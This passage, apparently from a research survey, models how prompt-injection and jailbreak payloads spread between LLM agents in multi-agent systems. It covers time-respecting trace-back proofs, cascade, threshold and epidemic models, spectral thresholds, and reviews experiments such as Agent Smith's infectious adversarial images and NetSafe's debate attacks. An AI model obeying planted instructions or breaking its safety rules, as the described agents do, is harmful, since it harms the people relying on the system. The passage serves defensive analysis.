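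Whether agents can read messages sent earlier in the same round matters when a log gives only the round in which a message was sent. In INFA-Guard they can, so a payload could go from agent A through B to D in a single round. In the graph that Yan and colleagues use, a payload advances one hop per round.

Suppose the agents in the six-agent system send exactly one message along each arrow, in this order: B→D, A→B, F→C, C→D, A→C, D→E, E→D. This order rules out some sources that the graph alone would allow.

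| Agent | Agents upstream in the graph | Agents that could have reached it in this order |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | none |
| B | A | A |
| C | A, F | A, F |
| D | A, B, C, E, F | B, C, E, F |
| E | A, B, C, D, F | B, C, D, F |
| F | none | none |

A is upstream of both D and E, but it couldn't have infected either, because B and C both wrote to D before they heard from A. Time-respecting paths, unlike paths in an ordinary graph, aren't transitive, so A can reach C and C can reach D even though A can't reach D. The right-hand column lists each agent's source set, which is Holme and Saramäki's term for every agent that could have started an infection that reached it within the period observed.

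The source set shrinks further if an infection lasts only a limited time in each agent. Holme and Saramäki describe a study that limited the time between one contact and the next and measured how much of a network was reachable. Reachability rose sharply when the limit reached about two days for mobile phone calls and about 30 minutes for airline passengers, which is roughly the minimum time for changing planes. For agents, the limit depends on how long a payload stays in their context or files.

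### A version that holds

The following assumptions are enough to prove that every infected agent traces back to an attacker:

1. The list of attackers includes every agent that anything outside the system has compromised.
2. An agent that isn't on the list becomes infected only because of a message that arrives along an arrow in the graph.
3. The sender of that message was already compromised when it sent it.
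4. There are finitely many events, and they have an order in time. A message arrives after its sender sends it, and an agent turns (becomes infected) after the message that turned it arrives.

**Theorem.** For every infected agent v, there is a time-respecting path from an attacker to v that arrives before v turns.

**Proof.** Suppose some infected agents have no such path. Since there are finitely many events, one of these agents, v, turned no later than the others. Because v isn't an attacker, a message from some in-neighbour u turned it, and u was already compromised when it sent that message.

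If u is an attacker, the message is itself a time-respecting path from an attacker to v, which contradicts the choice of v.

If u is infected, it turned before it sent the message, and so before v turned. No agent without a path turned earlier than v, so u must have one, and that path arrives at u before u turns. Adding the message from u to v at the end gives a time-respecting path from an attacker to v that arrives before v turns. This again contradicts the choice of v, so every infected agent has a path. ∎

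The published induction left out the time of infection, which gets earlier with every step backwards. Once the proof tracks this time, D and E can't each be the source of the other's infection, because whichever was infected first must have caught it from B or C.

Agents can also recover and be infected again. For example, an operator might clean up D, and E might then reinfect it. In that case, the theorem applies to each infection instead of each agent, and the proof is the same. The path for D's second infection might run from B to D to E and back to D.

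The theorem works for any definition of infection that satisfies its assumptions. An older model of social influence satisfies them automatically. In *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos studied how a product or idea spreads from a few initial adopters. In their independent cascade model, each new adopter gets one chance to win over each neighbour who hasn't adopted yet, with a fixed probability of success. Deciding the result of every possible attempt at random in advance doesn't affect the outcome. An arrow from one person to a neighbour is live if that attempt would succeed. A person ends up as an adopter if and only if a path of live arrows leads to them from an initial adopter.

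The "only if" half of that result is the trace-back claim. It needs no further argument about honest mistakes or hidden channels because the model gives agents no other way to adopt. Language-model agents can adopt in other ways, as the debates without attackers show.

### Dropping the assumptions one at a time

Suppose F opens a poisoned web page and nobody puts it on the list of attackers. If C then catches the infection from F, the trace ends at F, which looks like an ordinary agent. A weaker claim still holds, which is that every infected agent has a time-respecting path from some agent that went wrong without being infected by a compromised sender. In PropGuard, Yan and colleagues look for origins in this weaker sense. They treat a harmful state as a source if no other harmful state leads into it, and they can attribute a harmful state to a message, a tool, a memory or the agent itself.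 A source in PropGuard may therefore be an honest agent that made a mistake.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) is stricter. It records which user prompt or earlier tool result supplied each value in an agent's tool calls, and treats any source it can't match to those records as adversarial. Including every unknown source keeps the list of suspects complete, but presumably some of those sources are harmless.

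An incomplete list can also lead an analyst to blame the wrong source. In an experiment in *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026), three agents debated questions after all of them had received evidence containing a sentence that an attacker had inserted. The experimenters chose questions that all three models had answered correctly before the attack, and on which the attack made one of them switch. They also arranged for half of the teams to start with a wrong decision. After the debate, 59.5 percent of the teams' decisions were wrong, and teams went from right to wrong five times as often as from wrong to right. If an analyst listed only the agent known to have switched as the attacker, any agent that went wrong later would seem to have been misled by it, even though the inserted sentence could have misled the later agent directly.

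Suppose instead that the list of attackers is complete but the graph lacks a route between agents. A writes a note in a shared file and F reads it. F can be infected this way even though it has no incoming arrows in the graph, and so no agent upstream. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* describes another such route, in which an infected agent posts in a shared channel and other agents pick up the payload there, so the infected agent doesn't have to choose a recipient. The theorem holds again once the file and the channel are in the graph as nodes. The system's own records can supply some of these connections. *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (2026) links each write to a stored item with later reads of the same item, and links a tool result containing an identifier, such as a transaction number, with later tool calls that use it.

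If clean agents can infect others, whether the claim still holds depends on where they got the harmful content. In the earlier episode where C quoted A's planted instruction and D obeyed it, D had no compromised in-neighbour if infection means obeying, but the attacker was still upstream, along A→C→D. As long as clean agents only relay what they have received, the proof works with "carries the payload" in place of "is compromised". Only the rule about in-neighbours fails, but it is the easiest part for a detector to check.

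If clean agents can also produce the harmful content themselves, as F did by mistake, no part of the theorem holds. C can then count as infected even if the system has no attacker.

Events happen in some order whether or not anyone records it, so the theorem is still true if the log has no times. But an investigator then can't tell which paths respect time and has to suspect every agent upstream. In the table above, that would mean suspecting A of infecting E, which the message order made impossible.

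### What a path to an attacker leaves open

By the theorem, every infected agent is downstream of an attacker, but an agent downstream of an attacker may well be clean. *MADBench* (2026) measured how often honest agents in five-agent debates began with the right answer and had a wrong one after the debate round, which is almost the same test as Definition 3.1. With three compromised agents all giving the same wrong answer, the attack on the final output succeeded in 28.30 percent of cases. But at most 3.26 percent of the honest agents that began with the right answer changed to a wrong one. The attack evidently didn't need to convert many honest agents, perhaps because the compromised agents outnumbered them. The paper notes that more carefully designed proposals and supporting evidence might persuade more honest agents.

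That is far below the 35 to 40 percent in *SLMJury*, which had no attackers. The models and debate rules differed, and *SLMJury* counted only cases where the agents initially disagreed. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) found a rate closer to the lower figure, with agents switching options in only 4.1 to 5.2 percent of turns. Even when the experimenters privately instructed one agent to oppose another, the recipient changed its option in 7.7 percent of cases, compared with 6.4 percent without the instruction.

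The undefended runs in INFA-Guard also suggest that the task matters greatly, even when the type of layout stays the same. With agents based on the model Qwen3-235B-A22B in random layouts, 11.0 percent of agents behaved maliciously or incorrectly after three rounds on school mathematics questions, compared with 79.3 percent on common-sense questions. Both figures include ordinary mistakes.

The theorem also doesn't identify the attacker. If A and F both wrote to C before C became infected, both are in C's source set, and either or both could be attackers. Even if the investigator knows that A is an attacker and F is clean, a time-respecting path from A to C shows only that A could have infected C. If the list is complete and the other assumptions hold, A is the only candidate, but an investigator rarely knows that the list is complete. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways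 to record what agents do, makes a related point about responsibility. A log can record that a subagent produced a message, but not whether the outcome would have been different without it. Someone has to infer that or rerun the system with the message removed.

The claim about trees also needs qualifying, because the message graph may have too many arrows to be a tree. Suppose A is the attacker and B, C, D and E are all infected. There are six arrows among these five agents, but a tree on five agents has four. To get a tree, an investigator has to choose one infector for each infected agent from the compromised agents that wrote to it before it was infected. B and C can only have been infected by A, and E only by D. If D heard from both B and C before it was infected, either could have infected it, so two trees fit. If F is also an attacker and wrote to C in time, C has two possible infectors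 too, and there are four ways to arrange the agents into trees.

Sometimes there is no right answer about which neighbour caused an adoption. In the independent cascade model, when several new adopters try to win over the same neighbour in the same step, the order of their attempts is arbitrary, so which one gets the credit is arbitrary too. The same paper also describes a linear threshold model, in which each neighbour has a weight and a person adopts when the total weight of the neighbours who have adopted reaches that person's threshold. If B and C each have a weight of 0.3 for D, and D's threshold is 0.5, it takes both of them to win over D.

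Agents in debates are influenced by how many other agents hold an answer. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that agents starting in a correct majority ended up correct more than 97 percent of the time with every model tested, while a wrong majority suppressed their ability to correct themselves. Trace-back still works when several senders infect an agent jointly, provided that at least one of them was compromised. But a tree with only one infector for D would not show whether D needed to hear from both B and C or from just one of them. A defender could have saved D by blocking either sender in the first case, but would have had to block both in the second.

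### Whether a compromised neighbour makes infection likelier

In the other half of Property A.1, Zhou and colleagues prove that P(I | N) ≥ P(I), where I is the event that agent v is infected and N is the event that v has at least one compromised in-neighbour. This means that v is at least as likely to be infected when it has a compromised in-neighbour as it is overall.

They begin with the law of total probability:

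P(I) = P(I | N) × P(N) + P(I | not N) × P(not N)

The statement about paths implies that an agent with no compromised in-neighbour can't be infected, so P(I | not N) is zero and the last term disappears. This leaves P(I) = P(I | N) × P(N). Since P(N) is at most 1, P(I | N) is at least P(I).

By the same equation, if P(I) is above zero, a compromised in-neighbour multiplies the probability of infection by 1/P(N). For example, E reads only D. If D is compromised in 20 percent of runs and E is infected in half of those, E is infected in 10 percent of all runs but in 50 percent of the runs where D is compromised, which is 1/0.2 = 5 times as high.

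In a complete graph with an attacker, every other agent reads the attacker, so P(N) is 1 for each of them and P(I | N) equals P(I). Learning that one of these agents has a compromised in-neighbour therefore doesn't change the probability that it is infected. The same is true of a two-way star with the attacker at the hub. Zhou and colleagues comment that being close to a known attacker "significantly elevates" suspicion of an agent. That may be true in many systems, but it doesn't follow from the inequality, which allows for no increase at all and covers all compromised in-neighbours, including infected ones.

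The inequality can still hold when agents make honest mistakes, even though its proof fails. Honest mistakes make P(I | not N) greater than zero, so the proof can no longer drop the last term. But P(I) is a weighted average of P(I | N) and P(I | not N), so the inequality holds whenever agents with compromised in-neighbours become infected at least as often as agents without them. This is likely in most systems, and an experimenter can check it by counting how often each group becomes infected.

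Zhou and colleagues also claim a different inequality, that an agent is significantly more likely to have an attacker in its immediate neighbourhood if it is infected. Under the statement about paths, an infected agent must have a compromised in-neighbour, but that neighbour may be another infected agent, with the attacker several hops away.

An agent's infection can even make it less likely that its neighbor is the attacker. Suppose there is one attacker, equally likely to be at B or at D. An attacker at D sends E a crude instruction, which E usually refuses, so E becomes infected in 20 percent of those runs. An attacker at B plants a false claim, which D adopts in 80 percent of runs and argues for in its own words. E finds D's wording more convincing and becomes infected in 60 percent of all runs with the attacker at B. Once E turns out to be infected, the chance that the attacker is at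 D falls from 50 to 25 percent (0.1 out of 0.4), so an investigator who took E's infection as a sign that D was the attacker would be wrong three times out of four. The proven inequality still holds in this example, because a compromised D raises the probability that E is infected from 40 to about 44 percent.

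## How fast and how far compromise spreads

The communication graph limits how many agents an attacker can infect. If the attacker is at A in the six-agent system, B, C, D and E can become infected and F can't, whatever the payload contains. Most attacks infect fewer agents than the graph allows, because payloads often fail to get from one agent to the next. Researchers attach probabilities to the graph's arrows to estimate how many agents an attacker will infect, how soon and for how long.

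### One chance per arrow

The simplest way to do this is the independent cascade model from the previous section, with one chance of infection per arrow. Suppose every chance succeeds with probability 0.5 and the attacker is at A:

- B and C each read A, so each becomes infected with probability 0.5.
- D can catch the infection through B or through C. Each route works with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so both fail with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. D therefore becomes infected with probability 0.4375.
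- E reads only D, so its probability is 0.4375 × 0.5, or about 0.219.

These add up to about 1.66 expected infections besides A, well short of the four agents A can reach. The arrow from E back to D makes no difference, because E can't become infected before D does. A infects nobody in a quarter of individual runs, and all four agents become infected in about 9 percent.

The independence assumption also fails here when agents share a language model. Suppose a payload is equally likely to always work on their model or never work on it. Each arrow still transmits in half of the runs, but now all four agents become infected in those runs and none do in the others. The expected number of infections rises only from 1.66 to 2, while the chance that all four become infected rises from 9 to 50 percent.

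One chance per arrow suits a system that finishes its job in a single pass. In many systems, agents exchange messages for several rounds, and an infected agent may repeat the payload in each. If every repetition is a fresh attempt with probability 0.5, and infected agents never recover, the result is very different:

| Agent | One chance per arrow | A new chance every round, after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
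| B | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| D | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| E | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Expected infections besides A | 1.66 | 3.60 |

Given enough rounds, every agent that A can reach becomes infected, so the predicted spread equals the upper limit. This prediction is probably too pessimistic, because an agent that has refused a payload once will often refuse the same text again.

### When one neighbour is not enough

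In the threshold model from the previous section, an agent may need several compromised in-neighbours before it turns. Suppose it needs more than half of its in-neighbours to be compromised, and the attacker is again at A. B reads only A, so it turns. C reads A and F, which is exactly half, so it stays clean. D reads B, C and E, of which only B is compromised, so D and E stay clean too, and the attacker has infected only B. If half is enough, C also turns. D then has two compromised in-neighbours out of three, so it turns, and E turns after it. The attacker has then infected B, C, D and E.

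Under the stricter rule, two attackers can also infect more agents together than the total they would infect separately. An attacker at A infects only B, and an attacker at F infects nobody, but attackers at both A and F infect B, C, D and E. This can't happen in the independent cascade model, because a path of live arrows leads to each infected agent from at least one of the attackers, and that attacker would have infected it alone.

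The models also differ in whether clean neighbours protect an agent. In the threshold example, F protects C by staying clean. This doesn't help C in a cascade, where one successful message from A is enough to compromise it.

Whether a cascade or a threshold model fits better probably depends on the payload. An agent that obeys planted instructions needs to read them only once, which fits a cascade. A false answer in a debate is more like a threshold case, since the debate experiments found that agents tend to go along with a majority. So the same six agents could behave like a cascade under one attack and like a threshold model under another, and a rate measured for the first attack would be of little use in predicting the second.

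### Recovery

Infected agents don't always stay infected. The payload may drop out of an agent's context, or an operator may clean its files. Epidemiologists use three standard models, which differ in what happens after infection:

- Without recovery, an infected agent stays infected.
- With recovery and immunity, an agent recovers once and can't catch the same infection again.
- With recovery but no immunity, an agent can catch it again as soon as it has recovered.

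An agent that has only lost its context is best modeled as susceptible again, because it will read the next copy of the payload just as it read the first. Immunity requires a lasting change, such as a warning in the agent's instructions.

When agents can recover, the infection as a whole has a threshold, separate from the single-agent thresholds above. Suppose an infected agent has k readers, infects each clean reader with probability β per round, and recovers with probability δ per round. It stays infected for 1/δ rounds on average, so if nearly all its readers are clean during that time, it causes about kβ/δ new infections. Infections tend to multiply if this number is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. With β at 0.1 and δ at 0.25, an agent with three readers causes about 1.2 new infections, and an agent with two causes about 0.8.

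This way of thinking about software goes back to Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White's directed-graph model of computer viruses, published in 1991. Each node was a computer that could infect others along the graph's arrows, recover, and become infected again. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) compared such models with records of virus incidents in a large, stable population of PCs. Only a small fraction of known viruses had appeared in real incidents, partly because many were below the threshold for an epidemic. Those that did spread grew more slowly than exponentially. The study attributed this to people exchanging software locally, since a virus passed among the same few machines soon has few clean ones left to infect.

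A communication graph with fixed arrows also describes local exchange, so compromise should spread more slowly among agents that always message the same agents than among those that keep messaging new ones. The survey *Computer Virus Propagation Models* found no models that covered viruses using several routes at once, although viruses of the time already combined mass mailing with shared network drives. This limit also matters for agents, which can receive a payload by message, by file or from a web page.

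### Agent Smith and the logistic curve

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applied an epidemic model to agents that could read images. The payload was an image altered to make an agent that retrieved it break its safety rules and pass the image on. The agents chatted in random pairs, with one asking a question and the other answering. In the model, β is the probability that an infected questioner passes the image to a clean answerer.

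Let c be the infected share of the population, and γ the probability that an infected agent recovers in a given round. A clean agent becomes infected if it is answering this time (probability ½), its partner is infected (probability c), and the image gets across (probability β). The change in c per round is therefore

½βc(1 − c) − γc

A small infected share c grows if β is greater than 2γ and dies out otherwise. The factor of 2 arises because an infected agent can pass the image on only when it asks the question, which it does in half of its rounds. Growth stops when new infections and recoveries balance, at c = 1 − 2γ/β. For example, if β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, the infected share levels off at 75 percent.

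Above the threshold, the infected share follows a logistic curve, rising almost exponentially at first and flattening as infected agents meet fewer clean ones. Gu and colleagues report that nearly all agents were infected after 27 to 31 rounds of chat, with no further action by the attacker. A larger population offers little protection. With perfect transmission and no recovery, the infected share initially grows by half in each round, so going from 16,384 agents to about a million adds only about ten rounds to the time needed to infect nearly all of them.

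Some of the images failed when the attacker was allowed only small alterations. Most of those failures happened because a separate probability, α, was too low. α is the probability that an infected agent shows symptoms by breaking its safety rules. A model with only β and γ therefore describes how the image spreads, but not whether the agents carrying it do harm.

Lee and Tiwari saw the same S-shaped growth in their simulated town. From one infected agent, the infection reached the whole population in 4.7 turns with 10 agents, 6.3 with 20, about 7.0 with 30, about 9.7 with 40 and about 10.7 with 50. The number of turns per agent mostly fell as the population grew, from which they concluded that the infection spreads more efficiently in larger populations.

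In a logistic model, the time to full infection grows roughly with the logarithm of the population. The ratio of infection time to population size therefore falls as the population grows, and this doesn't show that compromise spreads more efficiently in larger groups. With constant odds of transmission, 50 agents should take about 1.7 times as long as 10. They took 2.3 times as long, which if anything suggests that the spread was less efficient in the larger group.

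A payload can also cross the threshold without becoming more persuasive. In the town, the infection lasted only if the payload included a sentence telling the language model to rate it as important. That sentence raised GPT-4o's average rating of the payload from 1.94 to 10 out of 10. In terms of the epidemic model, it mainly lowered the recovery rate.

### A model fitted to five agents

Random pairing ignores the communication graph. Xie and colleagues put it back in, with a rule that updates each agent separately. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i is infected in round t. In the next round it is

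sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

where the product runs over i's in-neighbours j. The first term covers an agent that was already infected and didn't recover. The second covers a clean agent that becomes infected. Each factor in the product is the probability that one particular in-neighbour fails to infect it, so one minus the product is the probability that at least one succeeds. If D is clean, B and C each have probability 0.5, E is clean and β is 0.5, the rule gives D a probability of 0.4375, as in the cascade example.

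Xie and colleagues derive the rule from the independent cascade, but their rule gives each infected agent a new chance to spread the payload in every round, as in the right-hand column of the table above. The rule also multiplies the neighbours' probabilities as if their infections were independent. This makes the calculation much simpler, but the infections are related if two neighbours caught the payload from the same source.

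To test the rule, Xie and colleagues used the neutral codeword described earlier. For each of four layouts they ran 20 trials with five agents and five rounds, and recorded the average share of infected agents. They then looked for the β and δ that best reproduced the curve. The typical error here is the square root of their mean squared error:

| Layout | Fitted β | Fitted δ | Infected after five rounds | Typical error |
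|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% | 3 points |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% | 3 points |
| Chain with some return arrows | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% | 7 points |
| Complete graph | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% | 4 points |

The errors are small, but the model fits two adjustable numbers to only four points per layout, since the first round supplies the starting value. In the star layout, at least one of those points is 100 percent, which almost any model of fast spread would match. The model wasn't used to predict any layout it hadn't already been fitted to.

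The fit also starts every agent at the same probability of infection, equal to the share infected after the first round, so it discards where the codeword entered. In a chain, the first agent reads no other agent's messages, so in the model its probability can never rise above this starting value.

The variation in β across layouts, from 0.37 to 0.92, is more troubling. Xie and colleagues intend β to measure how susceptible the agents are, with the graph accounting separately for who reads whom. The codeword was equally neutral in every layout, so β should have been about the same in each. Perhaps an agent that reads four messages gives less attention to each one, or perhaps the attempts of several neighbours aren't independent. Either way, β partly reflects the layout, so a value fitted to a chain can't safely be used to forecast a complete graph.

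The fitted value of β also depends on the formula. Xie and colleagues tried another version that adds up the influence of all in-neighbours and converts the total into a probability. In the star it fitted nearly as well, but with β at 1.00 instead of 0.67. In the chain it fitted much worse, with a typical error of 13 points. That may be partly because the search capped β at 1. Under this formula, a β of 1 gives a single infected neighbour at most a 63 percent chance of infecting the next agent each round, which is too low for a chain in which nearly every message compromised its recipient.

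The same exercise on logs of real attacks had a typical error of about 17 points. CrewAI and LangGraph, two frameworks for building multi-agent systems, both had a star layout, but CrewAI had a fitted β of 0.22 and a final infection of 42 percent, while LangGraph had a fitted β of 0.47 and a final infection of almost 100 percent. So how a framework routes and reuses messages can matter as much as the shape of its graph.

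The fits show only that a curve with two parameters can follow the rise of an infection in a small group, closely when the payload is a codeword and roughly when it is an attack. Xie and colleagues describe the threshold they derive from the model as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

### The threshold in a network

That threshold generalises the condition kβ/δ > 1 to agents with different numbers of readers. While few agents are infected, every sᵢ is small. Nearly every agent is clean, so the factor 1 − sᵢ is close to 1, and the chance of infection is close to β times the sum of the in-neighbours' probabilities. The update rule then becomes

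s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βM] s(t)

Here s(t) is the list of all the agents' probabilities, M is the adjacency matrix, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged.

Each round multiplies the list by the same matrix, so long-run growth depends on the matrix's eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of M is a number λ for which some pattern of values across the agents keeps its shape when M multiplies it, and is merely scaled by λ. The spectral radius ρ(M) is the largest absolute eigenvalue. The pattern that belongs to it eventually outgrows the others, and it grows by a factor of 1 − δ + βρ(M) per round. That factor is above 1 exactly when

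βρ(M) > δ

In a complete graph of five agents, each agent has four in-neighbours. If all agents have the same small value, multiplying by M gives each of them four times that value, so ρ(M) is 4. In a two-way star of five agents, the hub receives from the four others, and each of them receives only from the hub. If the hub has a value of 2 and the others each have 1, multiplying by M gives the hub 4 and the others 2 each. Every value doubles, so ρ(M) is 2.

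For the six-agent system, ρ(M) is 1, entirely because of the cycle between D and E. If β is 0.1, an infection can sustain itself when δ is below 0.4 in the complete graph, below 0.2 in the star, and below 0.1 in the six-agent system.

The earlier conditions are versions of this one. An infected agent stays infectious for 1/δ rounds on average and infects each clean reader with probability β in each round, so βρ(M)/δ corresponds to the average number of new infections per infected agent. In *Agent Smith*, this average is β/2γ. In the condition that each infected agent must meet more than 1/p others, it is the number of meetings times p.

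### Below the threshold, and still infected

Removing the arrow from E to D leaves the six-agent system without a cycle, and its spectral radius drops from 1 to 0. The entries of Mᵏ count the k-hop routes. The longest remaining route, A→B→D→E, has three hops, so M⁴ contains only zeros. If M scales some pattern by λ, M⁴ scales it by λ⁴, which must be 0, so every eigenvalue of M is 0.

The condition βρ(M) > δ now fails at every recovery rate, so no payload can sustain itself. But A can still reach B, C, D and E, and the cascade calculation at the start of this section still gives 1.66 expected infections. If every message succeeds, all four become infected.

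Suppose that every message succeeds and that each infected agent, including A, recovers after one round. The infection reaches B and C in round 1, D in round 2, and E in round 3. By round 4 it has reached every agent it could and died out. If the arrow from E to D is restored, E reinfects D in round 4, D reinfects E in round 5, and the two keep reinfecting each other.

In the codeword experiment, a one-way chain was below the threshold because its spectral radius is 0 and the fitted δ was 0.005. Even so, 92 percent of its agents were infected after five rounds.

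The spectral radius therefore indicates only whether an infection can sustain itself after its source is removed, not how bad the infection can get. In a system without cycles, an operator who removes the attacker can wait for the infection to die out, provided that agents recover. If the payload sits in files that nobody cleans, the recovery rate δ is close to zero and the wait could be very long. In a system with cycles, the infection may persist after the attacker is removed, even if every agent recovers fairly quickly.

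Even above the threshold, an infection can die out, particularly in a small system. Suppose the attacker has gone and only D and E are infected, with β at 0.5 and δ at 0.2. Since ρ(M) is 1, the system is well above the threshold, and the update rule predicts that each agent's chance of being infected will settle at 60 percent and stay there. But eventually both agents will be clean at the same time, and nothing will be left to reinfect them. Working through the possible states shows that this takes about 16 rounds on average. The rule doesn't predict this because it tracks averages and treats the two agents' infections as independent.

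Short runs cause the opposite problem, because a system above the threshold can finish with little infection. Xie and colleagues tested a filter that checks claims before passing messages on. In a star-shaped LangGraph system, its strictest setting cut the fitted β from 0.42 to 0.04 and final infection from 80 to 4 percent. The system was still above the threshold, because the fitted δ had fallen to 0.00 and any positive β exceeds that. The infection would grow in the long run, but the task ended first. For a task that lasts a few rounds, knowing the growth rate is more useful than knowing which side of the threshold the system is on.

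### Two classes of agents

A company may run thousands of agents, and a matrix with a row for each would be impractical. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) therefore groups agents into classes. The model is part of a wider analysis of dormant instructions planted in many agents, but it works for any payload that passes from agent to agent.

In the worked example, class N consists of networked agents, which can write messages and shared files. Class S consists of more isolated agents with tools, which still read some of what N produces. The matrix B (not to be confused with agent B) gives the expected number of lasting new infections that one infected agent causes before someone removes it:

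| Infected agent | New infections in N | New infections in S |
|---|---|---|
| One in N | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| One in S | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Classes N and S infect each other, so looking at each one separately understates the spread. An infection confined to N would shrink by a quarter in each generation, and one confined to S would shrink by more than half.

The eigenvalues of a two-by-two matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) solve λ² − (a + d)λ + (ad − bc) = 0. For this matrix, the equation is λ² − 1.20λ + 0.1175 = 0, and its larger solution is (1.20 + √0.97)/2, or about 1.092. Since this is above 1, early spread sustains itself on average.

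Counting infections by generation gives the same result. One infected agent in N causes 0.75 infections in N and 0.40 in S, a total of 1.15. Those lead to 1.26 infections in the next generation and 1.38 in the one after. From there the number of new infections grows slowly, by about 9 percent per generation, and doubles about every eight generations.

Matsuoka also gives a test for when the exchange between two classes tips the balance. If a and d are both below 1, the spectral radius is above 1 exactly when

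bc > (1 − a)(1 − d)

Following one infection around the loop explains the inequality. An infected agent in N leads to 1/(1 − a) = 4 infections within N, counting its own. Each of these causes 0.40 infections in S, which makes 1.6, and spread within S multiplies that by 1/(1 − d), or about 1.82, to give 2.9. Each of those causes 0.55 infections back in N, for a total of 1.6. This is more than the one infection that started the loop, so the number of infections grows with each pass.

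Matsuoka then supposes that the operator isolates messages, quarantines imported material, prevents changes to stored state and removes infected agents sooner. The top row of the matrix falls to 0.35 and 0.08, the bottom row to 0.10 and 0.12, and the spectral radius to 0.381. An infected agent in N now leads to a total of about 0.7 further infections across all later generations.

A smaller reduction would also get below the threshold. The loop would shrink if infections from N to S fell from 0.40 to under 0.25 and nothing else changed, or if the operator removed infected agents in both classes about 9 percent sooner. But these calculations depend on the entries, and Matsuoka says that all of them are synthetic, chosen for illustration and not estimated from any real system. The fall from 1.092 to 0.381 therefore shows what such controls would do if they changed the entries in this way, but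 it isn't evidence that they do.

Real entries would take some work to measure. Matsuoka breaks each one down into five factors:

- how often an infected agent contacts agents of the other class
- how long it stays active
- the probability that the payload is delivered
- the probability that it works on the receiver
- the probability that it persists there

Two contacts a day for four days, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5, would give the 0.40 in the table. The three probabilities correspond roughly to the steps of a single hop, which experiments already measure. Contact rates and removal times depend on the company that runs the agents, and laboratory attack success rates don't include them.

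The threshold also rests on four assumptions. The expected number of new infections per agent must be finite, conditions must stay roughly constant, infected agents of the same class must act independently, and clean agents must not start to run out. Matsuoka lists the ways in which real fleets violate them:

- Agents share the same underlying models.
- Their credentials are linked, so that losing one may expose others.
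- The number of agents is finite.
- Defenders react.
- The pattern of who contacts whom changes over time.

A finite fleet and an alert defender slow an infection down, so the matrix will overestimate its spread. Shared models make outcomes more extreme, as in the cascade where either all four agents were compromised or none were. If most payloads fail completely on a fleet's shared model, its average spectral radius could be below 1, yet the one payload that works could still compromise most of its agents. Matsuoka also leaves out infections that reach many agents at once from a common source, such as a software update, because no infected agent caused them. The number of agents that installed the update is a better measure of how far such an infection spread than any eigenvalue.

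## What experiments show about the shape of the network

Experiments have given conflicting results about which network layout spreads compromise most. *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a star did worst and a chain did best. *A Troublemaker with Contagious Jailbreak Makes Chaos in Honest Towns* (Men, Cao and colleagues, 2024) found that a star held the attack back slightly better than a line, while a complete graph let it through. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that the safest layout was a mesh, where agents have many links but not every possible one.

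Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in where the experimenters put the attacker, how they let agents use what they read, and what they counted as success.

### One attacker and five honest agents

*NetSafe*, first released as a preprint in 2024, is the usual source for the claim that highly connected systems are more vulnerable. Yu and colleagues ran six agents on GPT-4o-mini and instructed one of them to defend wrong answers. Each agent answered alone in the first of ten rounds, then read its neighbours' latest answers and reasons before answering again in each of the other nine. In different networks, the attacker was at the end of a chain, the root of a tree or the centre of a star. They also tested a cycle and a complete graph, in which all positions are equivalent.

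The measure was the average accuracy of the honest agents. On 153 true-or-false statements of fact, these were the percentages in the last round:

| Layout | No attacker | One attacker | Two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.7 | 84.2 | 81.4 |
| Cycle | 91.8 | 78.2 | 71.7 |
| Binary tree | 92.6 | 75.0 | 63.4 |
| Star | 92.9 | 66.8 | 57.0 |
| Complete graph | 93.5 | 80.4 | 58.5 |

With one attacker, accuracy in the star fell from 95.0 percent in the first round to 66.8 percent in the last, the 29.7 percent drop reported in the paper's abstract. But the complete graph, which has the most links, finished ahead of the cycle and the tree with one attacker. On mathematics questions it finished ahead of every other layout, although the attacker made little difference there, lowering accuracy by between 3.5 and 4.9 points in each layout. With two attackers, the complete graph lost its advantage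 on the factual statements. The second attacker lowered its accuracy by another 21.9 points, more than in any other layout.

The spectral radius doesn't predict this ranking either. If links run both ways, it is 5 for the complete graph, 2 for the cycle and 1.9 for the tree, yet one attacker did less damage in the complete graph than in the other two. That isn't surprising, because the spectral radius indicates whether an infection can continue after its source stops, and this attacker kept arguing until the end.

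The star in these experiments was probably a hub whose five outer agents were also linked in a ring, so that each outer agent read two neighbours as well as the hub. Yu and colleagues report an efficiency (a measure of how short the routes between agents are) of 0.833 for the network and a centrality of 0.544 for the attacker. Both values exactly match this layout. Without the ring, they would be 0.667 and 0.707.

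Yu and colleagues also varied the attacker's position, this time using common-sense questions. The honest agents lost 10.6 points when the attacker was at the centre of the star and 7.0 when it was in the outer ring. The gap is small, perhaps because three agents still read its messages when it is in the outer ring.

The language model made a bigger difference than the layout. With Claude 3 Haiku, accuracy on the factual statements ended at 28.6 percent in the chain, 9.4 percent in the star and between 15 and 20 percent in the other three layouts. Random guessing would get about half of these statements right, so the honest agents were mostly giving the attacker's answers. The chain was still the best layout and the star the worst, but Haiku did far worse in a chain than GPT-4o-mini did in a star.

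### What one more arrow does

A new arrow gives its reader one more source. A compromised source can pass the payload to the reader, while a clean one may correct what the reader receives from others. Which effect is stronger depends on the direction of the arrow and on how the reader combines its sources.

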